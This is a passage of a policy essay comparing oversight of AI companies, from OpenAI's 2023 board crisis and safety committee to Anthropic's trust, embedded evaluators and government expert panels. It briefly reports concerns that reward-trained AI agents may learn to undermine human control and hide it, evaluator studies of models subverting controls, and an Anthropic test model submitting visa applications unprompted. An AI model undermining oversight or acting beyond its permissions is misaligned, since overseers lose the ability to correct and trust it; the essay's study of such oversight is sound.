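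Over the weekend investors pressed for Altman's return. Many employees were about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale in doubt. By Monday Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to join them, and more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it too and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Microsoft already supplied the computers OpenAI used to train its models and had a licence to much of its technology, so the threat to rebuild the company elsewhere was believable.

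The directors had no legal obligation to give in, and could have run OpenAI with whoever stayed. But the researchers who left would then have built the same technology at Microsoft, whose directors had no duty to OpenAI's mission, so holding firm might have defeated the purpose of the board's power. Sutskever later testified that the board had also discussed a merger with Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees. Late on 21 November the directors agreed to bring Altman back, and D'Angelo was the only one of the four to keep a seat.

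The board made its position worse by explaining so little. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had withheld information from the directors and misinformed them about the company's safety processes. Some employees might have hesitated to sign the letter if they had heard this on the first day. But it probably wouldn't have been enough, because employees stood to lose so much money and so many of them trusted Altman.

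OpenAI's board did well on all but the last of the four questions. The decision was open, the directors departed sharply from the default course, and the company obeyed them for a few days. But employees could have moved to Microsoft within weeks, whereas people who hated the Federal Reserve's interest rates in 1980 had no other American central bank to use.

The attempt may even have backfired. Caputo thought the new directors seemed less worried about catastrophic harm from AI than the old ones, and wrote that almost half of OpenAI's safety researchers had left by October 2024. Some may have left for other reasons, since rival companies were hiring.

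### A committee that can hold back a model

In May 2024 OpenAI's new board set up a Safety and Security Committee. Altman was a member until September, when OpenAI made the committee independent under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. OpenAI agreed to brief the committee on the safety evaluations of major models. Together with the full board, the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with its concerns.

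Caputo doubted that an independent board would be enough, because the directors depended on information from people Altman controlled. One team at OpenAI tested models for dangerous abilities and reported to a Safety Advisory Group, which chose the cases to send to the company's leaders and the board. The chief executive appointed the group's members after consulting the board, and they had no protection from dismissal. If the testers thought a model was dangerous and the group disagreed, the group could recommend doing nothing.

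Caputo wanted the board to approve appointments to these groups, and their members to have protection from removal and a budget that did not depend on the company's growth. The Supreme Court's decision in *Slaughter* does not prevent this, because it concerns officials who use the government's power. A private company can promise its safety staff any job security it likes, but getting a chief executive to agree to it is harder.

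OpenAI made some firmer promises in October 2025, when it wanted to become a more conventional company. The attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based, supervise charities and could have gone to court to stop the change, but they let it proceed on conditions. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the new company and kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. On safety and security questions, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits.

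The committee stayed with the Foundation. Under the terms, the committee can require the company to take safety measures, up to halting a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit the release. Its chair cannot be a director of the company but can attend the company's board meetings and receive safety information.

These terms address part of what went wrong in 2023. Dismissing Altman forced every employee to choose a side, but few would resign over a month's delay to a model. A chief executive who defied the committee would also risk action by two state attorneys general. However, at the time of the agreement, all eight of the Foundation's directors except Kolter also sat on the company's board, so they were mostly supervising themselves.

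It isn't clear whether the committee has ever delayed a release. Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press in November 2025, because the committee's proceedings are confidential. Altman postponed one model that July to allow more safety tests, but he announced this as the company's decision. Cotra noted in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (September 2026) that both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported slowing some of their training to improve safety, after a series of incidents of AI models misbehaving. OpenAI's committee may or may not have had a part in that.

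An article in Just Security complains that the committee, whose decisions are not public, did not prevent OpenAI from adding mental health features to ChatGPT despite calls for caution. This is weak evidence that the committee is useless, since it may have required changes to those features without outsiders knowing. Managers may also fix a model in advance because they expect the committee to object, in which case outsiders would see no delay. The secrecy makes it equally hard to show that the committee has been effective.

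### Christiano's forecast

AI companies evidently trust few people to oversee them. Paul Christiano, a leading researcher on how to keep AI systems under human control, joined the Foundation's board and the committee in September 2026. He had worked at OpenAI years earlier and had been one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust. METR, which now evaluates both companies' models, began inside a research organisation he founded.

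In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) said he joined because he thought there was a meaningful risk that people would permanently lose control of AI very soon, and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make that risk acceptable. He put the risk at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over three years. These figures imply an average risk of about 6 percent in each of the second and third years, so he expected the danger to grow. He stressed that the numbers were only his personal beliefs.

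Christiano's argument starts with AI systems that can do AI research. Better systems would produce more and better automated researchers, which would improve the systems further. He thought this loop might be strong enough to overcome shortages of computing power, and that the first six months after full automation could bring more progress in algorithms than the previous decade. He was very unsure when full automation would come, and thought it could easily take anywhere from several months to several years.

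Companies also train AI agents to get as much reward as possible. Christiano worried that this could teach them to undermine human control and hide what they had done, and he thought recent incidents had shown that the worry was more than theoretical. A sudden acceleration would make the technical problem harder and the consequences of failure worse. He believed that reducing the risk to an acceptable level would take coordination between countries, but that developers could do a lot on their own, including slowing down when necessary.

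Much of this danger would arise inside a company, while its models were helping to build their successors and before it released the new models, so the power to halt a release would come too late. The committee's wider power to require safety measures could matter more, if it covers how OpenAI trains its models and uses them internally. There is a good case that it does, because the 2025 terms give the committee oversight of the company's safety practices in general. But a dispute over an unfinished model would test the committee much more than postponing a product would.

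Christiano wrote that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge every AI developer by "externally verifiable behavior and results". His own committee does badly by that standard while its decisions are secret.

### The trust that elects Anthropic's directors

Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The company chose the first five trustees, and since then the trustees have elected their successors. The trustees have no financial interest in the company. The Trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect some of Anthropic's directors, starting with one of five and rising to a majority as time passed and the company raised more money. Its appointees now make up a majority of the board, according to Tech Policy Press' *What AI Companies Can Learn From the Oversight Board*.

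Anthropic's Trust has less direct power than OpenAI's old board had. The trustees do not hire or dismiss the chief executive themselves but choose directors who can, and those directors must balance the company's public mission against its profits. If the trustees disliked how Anthropic was developing a model, they could complain to the directors and, if that failed, replace the ones they had elected.

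Most changes to the Trust need the consent of the trustees and the company's board. But under what Anthropic called failsafe provisions, a large enough majority of shareholders can change the Trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. The company described this as a precaution because the structure was experimental, and said the required majority would rise as the Trust became more powerful.

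Anthropic has not published the agreement, so outsiders can't tell how well the Trust is protected from shareholders who want to change it. Suppose founders and employees who supported the Trust held 30 percent of the votes. They could block any change if it required 75 percent of the votes, but the other shareholders could outvote them if it required only 65 percent. The Tech Policy Press article describes the Trust as working in "near-total opacity" and the shareholders' powers as little understood.

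The same article criticises the trustees' one-year terms. This seems a smaller problem, because the trustees themselves decide who stays. Short terms are much more dangerous when the person being supervised controls renewal, as the chief executive did with OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, whose members changed every year.

No dispute between the Trust and Anthropic's management seems to have become public. The trustees may have agreed with the managers, settled disagreements privately, or avoided a fight they expected to lose. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School, whom Caputo quotes, was sceptical that either Anthropic's structure or OpenAI's would restrain the profit motive. The Trust has the legal power to replace most of the board, but OpenAI's directors had more legal power than that in 2023. If Anthropic's employees and investors turned against a decision by the Trust's directors,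 they would have much of the leverage that OpenAI's employees and investors had.

Dario Amodei has cited the Trust as an example of accountability but says more is needed. Writers in Tech Policy Press agree on both points and suggest learning from Meta's Oversight Board. They are not neutral, since they describe Suzanne Nossel, who joined the Oversight Board in 2021, as a colleague.

### Nine days at Google, six years at Meta

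On 26 March 2019, Google announced an eight-member council of outside experts to advise it on the ethics of AI and other new technologies. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her statements about transgender people and immigrants. Another member withdrew. Google cancelled the council on 4 April, before it had held any of the four meetings planned for that year.

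The council could only have given advice, so Google lost little by cancelling it. Google did so because employees objected to one of the council's members, not to anything it had decided. Four years later, OpenAI's employees objected to a decision by the company's board and got it reversed. A company that depends on scarce engineers has trouble keeping an overseer that most of them reject.

Meta's Oversight Board has operated since 2020. Its members, about twenty lawyers, academics, journalists and others, review the company's decisions to remove or keep posts on Facebook and Instagram. Meta funds the board through an irrevocable trust and can't dismiss members over rulings it dislikes. The board's decisions on individual posts bind the company, but its policy recommendations are advisory.

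Meta's Oversight Board decided its best-known case in May 2021. It upheld Facebook's decision to suspend Donald Trump after the attack on the US Capitol, but objected that an indefinite suspension had no basis in the company's rules. Facebook changed the penalty to two years and later restored the account. Douek (2024), in *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, credits the board with achieving meaningful independence, bringing about some real reforms to Meta's content moderation, and making a completely opaque process easier to see. Chu (2026), in *The Role of Quasi-Judicial Oversight in Global Tech Platform Governance*, also finds that the board has influenced Meta's policies and made the company more transparent.

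By the board's own count, Meta has acted on about three quarters of its recommendations. That figure has the same weakness as the FDA's 88 percent, because it includes changes Meta might have made anyway. The board's limited influence was clearer in January 2025, when Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and relaxed its rules on hateful speech without consulting the board. Three months later, the board complained that Meta had acted hastily.

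Meta's Oversight Board is more independent than any oversight body that AI companies have built, and it has had more visible effects. But it has binding power only over decisions that cost Meta very little, such as whether to restore a post. An AI company that delayed a major model for several months could lose customers and investors to a competitor.

### Evaluators with desks

In September 2026 Amodei promised outside evaluators much deeper access to Anthropic, and Altman soon made a similar pledge for OpenAI. The companies also signed a White House accord that commits them to working with external auditors or evaluators. The terms they eventually agreed to differ considerably.

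METR's evaluators at Anthropic have the most access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team can use company equipment, workspace and internal tools. OpenAI named four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month study of whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception.

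| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A few models, including at least one for internal use only, and selected tests |
| Reports | Risk assessments | Two | One, on released models only |
| Company's control over reports | Can redact non-public information | Can request redactions of confidential information | Can request redactions of non-public information |
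| What evaluators may disclose about limits | Whether redactions affected important findings | How redactions affected their conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused |

Under these terms, evaluators can tell the public or the company's directors that something is wrong, but they cannot stop the company from training or releasing a model.

Of the other two organisations, METR plans to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, in which a model learns by trial and error. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work.

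Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI brought in credible evaluators when nobody was forcing it to, but points out that Altman had promised them the same access as employees. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to what employees have. Many AI safety researchers made the same complaint, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). They are right that OpenAI has not kept the promise, but evaluators can still see much that it had not generally shown to outsiders, including the reasoning that models write out before they answer.

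### Who controls the report

The companies seem to have worried more about publication than access. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) quotes unnamed people who said that both companies privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that trade secrets would reach their rivals. One proposal was to have company employees watch the evaluators work.

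The final terms are still better than OpenAI's old ones. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI said it reviewed and approved outside assessors' publications for confidentiality and accuracy. Its contracts treated the results of tests on unreleased models as confidential. Under its agreement with Apollo, OpenAI may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

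Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. A delay is reasonable if it is short and the problem is a flaw that someone could exploit, but it is harder to justify when the finding is that the company's safety tests are poor.

Boero (2026) explains in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic has no veto over METR's conclusions. Two reports from 5 November show this in practice. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed one of Anthropic's early warning thresholds. A company with full control over the text might well have preferred to omit that.

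The other report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is about how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. METR listed the important kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss, and added that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

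Anthropic has a serious reason for the redactions: publishing a way to speed up AI research could make the race more dangerous. The biosecurity board wanted a similar compromise for the bird flu papers. But here the company under examination decides what is too sensitive to publish, and it has commercial reasons to redact more than necessary. Readers have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they cannot see, on a question METR itself is uncertain about.

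Evaluators' financial ties to AI companies are another difficulty. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers its computing costs and must approve the staff Transluce sends. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators in the company. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic has also said that evaluators should not own shares in the company they examine.

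Cotra raises a deeper problem that better contracts would not solve. Companies don't make standard safety claims that outsiders could check, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. A bank examiner can compare a bank's capital with a legal minimum, but an AI evaluator has no equivalent threshold. For now, Cotra would rather have companies publish more of the evidence than rely on anyone's private judgement.

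Evaluators may still change what a company does. When OpenAI launched gpt-oss, a model that outsiders can download and retrain, it did its own retraining to estimate how dangerous a malicious user could make the model. By OpenAI's own account, outside assessors reviewed this work and their feedback led it to change its method, though it did not adopt every recommendation. The feedback changed a test rather than the decision to release the model, and a company can accept that kind of advice without giving up anything it badly wants.

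Transluce's complete findings, including those about models that OpenAI uses only internally, will go to the Safety and Security Committee. Christiano and the other members will see findings that the public cannot, and unlike Transluce, they can order OpenAI to act on them. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not yet settled the terms.

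## Public expert panels on AI

Much of the advice from committees inside AI companies is secret, but California's AI experts published their recommendations in June 2025, so they can be compared with SB 53, the law Governor Gavin Newsom signed that September. The law follows the recommendations on several points. But the legislature had passed many of the same ideas a year earlier in a bill that Newsom vetoed, so the experts' main contribution was probably to make a milder version acceptable to him.

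The European Union and the United Nations have scientific panels on AI too. The EU's panel can send regulators a formal alert about a dangerous model, though it appears that no alert has been made public. The UN's panel is not allowed to prescribe policy. The Trump administration has assigned the subject to a task force of officials.

### A veto and a second bill

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It covered AI models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, pay for yearly audits and be able to shut a model down. The bill would also have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as an attack with mass casualties.

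Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that a rule based on cost and size did not cover smaller models that might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. He turned for advice to Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California judge who heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They led a working group of researchers that published a draft report in March 2025 and the final version on 17 June.

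Newsom had some idea of what he would hear, because Li, who also runs an AI company, had publicly opposed SB 1047 a few weeks before the legislature passed it. But the group wrote that evidence of serious dangers, including AI helping novices make biological weapons, had grown even since its March draft. It did not advise the state to leave AI alone, though it took no position on any particular bill.

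| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Working group (June 2025) | SB 53 (signed September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plans | Write, publish with redactions, and follow | Tell the public more about safety practices and tests | The largest developers must publish and follow them |
| Outside checks | Yearly audits from 2026 | Independent testing, with legal protection for researchers | No audits, but the largest developers must disclose outside evaluators' role |
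| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | A government system for collecting reports | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protect them, even if no law has been broken | Protects employees who work on the most serious risks |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | No such proposal | No such rule |
| Who is covered | Models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Don't rely on computing power alone, or on company size | Models above 10²⁶ operations, with the heaviest duties for companies above $500 million in revenue |

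The legislature was most willing to follow the group's advice where companies had already acted. Sixteen AI companies had promised in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks, and Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. The law added a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for large developers that break their own published frameworks. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2 percent of that revenue.

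The group had less success with outside checks. A summer 2025 version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement before the final vote. They also left out the legal protection for outside researchers, who can lose access to a model or face a lawsuit for testing its safeguards without permission.

The threshold also departs from the group's advice. The group considered computing power the most practical measure but wanted regulators to combine it with others. It also thought a company's size was a poor guide to the danger of its models. Under SB 53, a start-up with $100 million in revenue and a very powerful model has to report serious incidents but doesn't have to publish a safety framework.

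### What the working group changed

The history of SB 53 is the best evidence that the group mattered. In early 2025 the bill contained only whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing centre. On 9 July, three weeks after the final report, Wiener added the safety frameworks and incident reports, saying he was drawing on the group's recommendations. Newsom's office also credited the report when he signed the bill.

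Politicians have good reasons to credit experts whether or not the experts changed anything. Wiener had already put safety plans and incident reports in SB 1047, so he did not need the working group to suggest them. He needed a governor who would sign them, because California's legislature has not overridden a veto in more than forty years. Without the working group, the state would probably have passed the narrow whistleblower bill in 2025 or had another fight over a broad one.

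Newsom might have signed a milder bill anyway. He said in his veto message that he wanted to work with the legislature on the subject, and he may have wanted a respectable report mainly as political cover. Even so, the report gave him and Wiener a text they could both cite. The working group probably brought forward a modest transparency law by a year or so. That effect is real, but much smaller than deciding whether California would regulate the most powerful models at all.

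SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, so it is too early to judge whether it will last, but it has already had some influence elsewhere. In December 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed a similar law after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied it. Outsiders could make the accusation only because they had a published framework to compare with the company's conduct.

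The main threat to SB 53 comes from the federal government. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI rules that could have made the law pointless before it passed. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He can't repeal a state law by executive order, but a judge could block SB 53, and Congress could still override it.

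### Europe's formal alert

The EU's AI Act of 2024 handles Newsom's objection to size thresholds differently. It presumes that a general-purpose model, one that can do many kinds of task, poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. Developers of such models must assess and reduce the risks. The Act also provides for a scientific panel of independent experts who can flag dangerous models below the threshold.

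The European Commission, the EU's executive, chooses the panel's members, and its rules allow up to 60. Members must be independent of AI developers and may not take instructions from anyone. They mostly advise the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, on matters such as how to test those models.

The panel's distinctive power is the "qualified alert", which it can send to the AI Office if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete EU-wide risk or belongs in the systemic-risk category. It has to give its reasons and the relevant facts. The Commission may then demand documents from the developer, test the model itself, or hire experts to do so. If the Commission finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue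 or €15 million, whichever is higher.

An alert does not oblige the Commission to act, so the panel's power is still advisory. But the experts can use it to raise a subject that officials would rather avoid. The American biosecurity board, by contrast, could advise on the bird flu papers only because the government had asked it to. If the Commission ignores an alert and the model later causes harm, there will at least be a dated record for officials to explain.

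The panel may struggle to know when to send an alert because companies hold much of the relevant evidence, such as tests of unreleased models. It can ask the Commission to request information, but the request has to be well supported, which is difficult for experts who don't yet know what they are looking for. Whistleblowers and published evaluations may be better sources.

The lack of a public alert so far is weak evidence about the panel, because the Commission's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models began only on 2 August 2026, and an alert based on a company's secrets might remain confidential. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the EU has also postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI by 16 months. Those rules cover uses such as hiring rather than the general-purpose models the panel watches,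 but the delay suggests that European governments are in no hurry to be strict.

### Forty experts who may not prescribe

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a far larger audience and less power. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel's 40 members review existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. They must produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year and may also publish shorter briefs. Military AI is outside their remit.

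The rules for choosing members were meant to keep any one country or company from dominating the panel. The Secretary-General had to hold an open call and recommend 40 people for three-year terms, with no more than two of the same nationality or affiliation and no UN employees. Three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, according to the Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact*. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize winner, now co-chair the panel.

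Governments created the United Nations' AI panel without a vote, but the United States insisted on a vote on its members. On 12 February 2026 the General Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed. The American representative called the panel "a significant overreach", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Ukraine abstained over the Russian member's alleged ties to a state-owned bank. Two Americans serve on the panel in a personal capacity.

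Tony Oweke of the Council on Foreign Relations, who represented developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, compares the AI panel with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Governments help choose the climate panel's questions, review its drafts and approve its summaries. This process takes six or seven years per assessment and gives governments many chances to weaken the wording, but they find it harder afterwards to dismiss conclusions they have approved. Developing countries wanted governments to have a larger role in the AI panel, but richer countries refused.

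A climate-style schedule, with about six years between reports, would be too slow for AI. The panel cites a study in which the length of software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that pace, that length grows three- to eightfold between annual reports and more than a thousandfold over six years. Independence from governments therefore has the practical benefit of letting a panel report faster, in addition to its scientific benefit.

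### A report within four months

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) says that reliable ways to keep control of highly autonomous AI systems do not exist. The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and published the report on 1 July, after a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. The report describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may not have clear evidence of a danger until it is too late to act on it. It also finds that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models.

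Ressa and Bengio were openly alarmed. Bengio said in the United Nations (2026) announcement that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm. But Tanner and colleagues report that both co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. Mila, the Montreal research institute Bengio founded, reports that the co-chairs called the document a common baseline for governments.

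This division of labour is sensible, but it makes the panel's influence very hard to detect. The report makes no recommendations that a government could follow by tightening its rules or reject by doing nothing. The evidence dilemma comes close to being one, however, because if waiting for clear evidence may mean waiting too long, governments should presumably act before the evidence is clear.

Much of the content of the UN panel's report was already available. The earlier International AI Safety Report, which Bengio led with experts nominated by about 30 governments, covers many of the same risks. The UN panel's contribution was to present this material to all 193 member states at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July.

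There is a little evidence that this mattered. Before the Geneva meeting, the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments ranked help with building their own AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. In a later discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise, some participants thought the panel's report had extended the UN's agenda beyond capacity-building into safety and security. Others found the Geneva talks abstract and the way forward unclear.

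The panel's next annual report is due before the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. Before then, it plans briefs on the environment, child safety and how well existing rules work. The last could be the most useful, because governments have dozens of sets of AI rules to copy but very little evidence about which ones work. No further Dialogue is scheduled after New York, although the members' terms run until February 2029.

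### Who pays the experts?

Four of the panel's forty members work mainly for large American technology companies, according to Oweke. Excluding everyone with such ties would have been difficult, since companies fund much AI research and have the most direct knowledge of the leading models. In July, Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three colleagues argued in Tech Policy Press that the preliminary report had not established the panel's independence.

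The dispute grew in September, when Ahmed (2026) reported in Byline Times, in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies whose technology it assesses. According to Ahmed, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest in response.

The panel's rules deal with only part of this problem. Candidates have to disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest to the UN, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. But the resolution doesn't require the UN to publish them, and it doesn't specify when a member should sit out a discussion. Members also promise not to take instructions from any government or other source, but that promise doesn't cover the subtler influence of money they have received or hope to receive. In February, the British representative urged the new members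 to agree on working procedures and publish them.

The panel's own funding is more open. The resolution invites voluntary contributions from states, companies and foundations, and requires the UN to make them public. The preliminary report lists Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund as donors, and in it the panel's secretariat acknowledges that the panel could not have done its work without them.

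None of this shows that money changed the findings. The report warns about concentrated power, lost jobs and systems that don't follow their instructions, so it is hardly an advertisement for AI companies. But these warnings don't prove the panel is independent, because some early investors in Anthropic also fund work on catastrophic risks from AI and would welcome them. The panel could best address the suspicion by publishing its members' disclosures and naming who drafted each chapter. If it doesn't, governments that dislike a finding will have an easy excuse to ignore it.

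### Officials with 120 days

The American government objected to the UN panel and set up its own body eight months later. On 4 October 2026 Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force", a group of officials under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026), besides the leaders named at the time, it includes the vice president, the defence and Treasury secretaries and the investor David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI. It is supposed to report within 120 days on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should be responsible for.

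The administration had already answered much of that question, though on paper it is very open. In June Trump had signed an executive order asking developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to their most advanced models before release. Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out any compulsory licence or permit. A few days before the task force was created, AI executives signed an accord at the White House. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) describes it as an agreement under which they would largely police themselves. The task force's job includes putting that accord into practice.

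So the officials started with a voluntary system and had to work out how to run it. They could still recommend binding rules, and a cabinet-level group has a better chance than an outside panel of persuading a president to change course. But no new laws or rules came up at the first official meeting, on 15 October, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), which relies on a White House account.

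The details they have to settle could matter a lot. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, is to build a system for AI companies to warn the government early about hacks, safeguard failures and similar problems. The task force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Its leaders told companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", but no law backs them, so it isn't clear what penalty they had in mind. California, by contrast, can fine a company that fails to report a serious incident.

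Clayton may also let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). As chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, he oversaw FINRA, the American brokers' self-regulatory organisation, which can fine brokers or expel them from the business. These penalties are effective because federal law requires most brokers to belong to FINRA and the commission supervises its rules. An AI body that companies could leave freely would have much less power over them.

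At its first meeting, the task force commissioned a report from outside experts on the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The council will examine cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other technology open to misuse, and "model control and accountability", according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. Unlike a committee of full-time officials, the council has to follow the Federal Advisory Committee Act's rules on open meetings and balanced membership. But the members Trump named in March 2026 included Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, whose companies have a great deal to lose from strict rules.

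The third of those subjects gives the council the most room to depart from the government's plans. If its members concluded that companies cannot reliably control their most advanced models, a voluntary accord would be hard to defend as sufficient. By early December, neither the council's report nor any further work from the task force appeared to be public. The task force's report is due around 12 February 2027, 120 days after the task force adopted its charter on 15 October.
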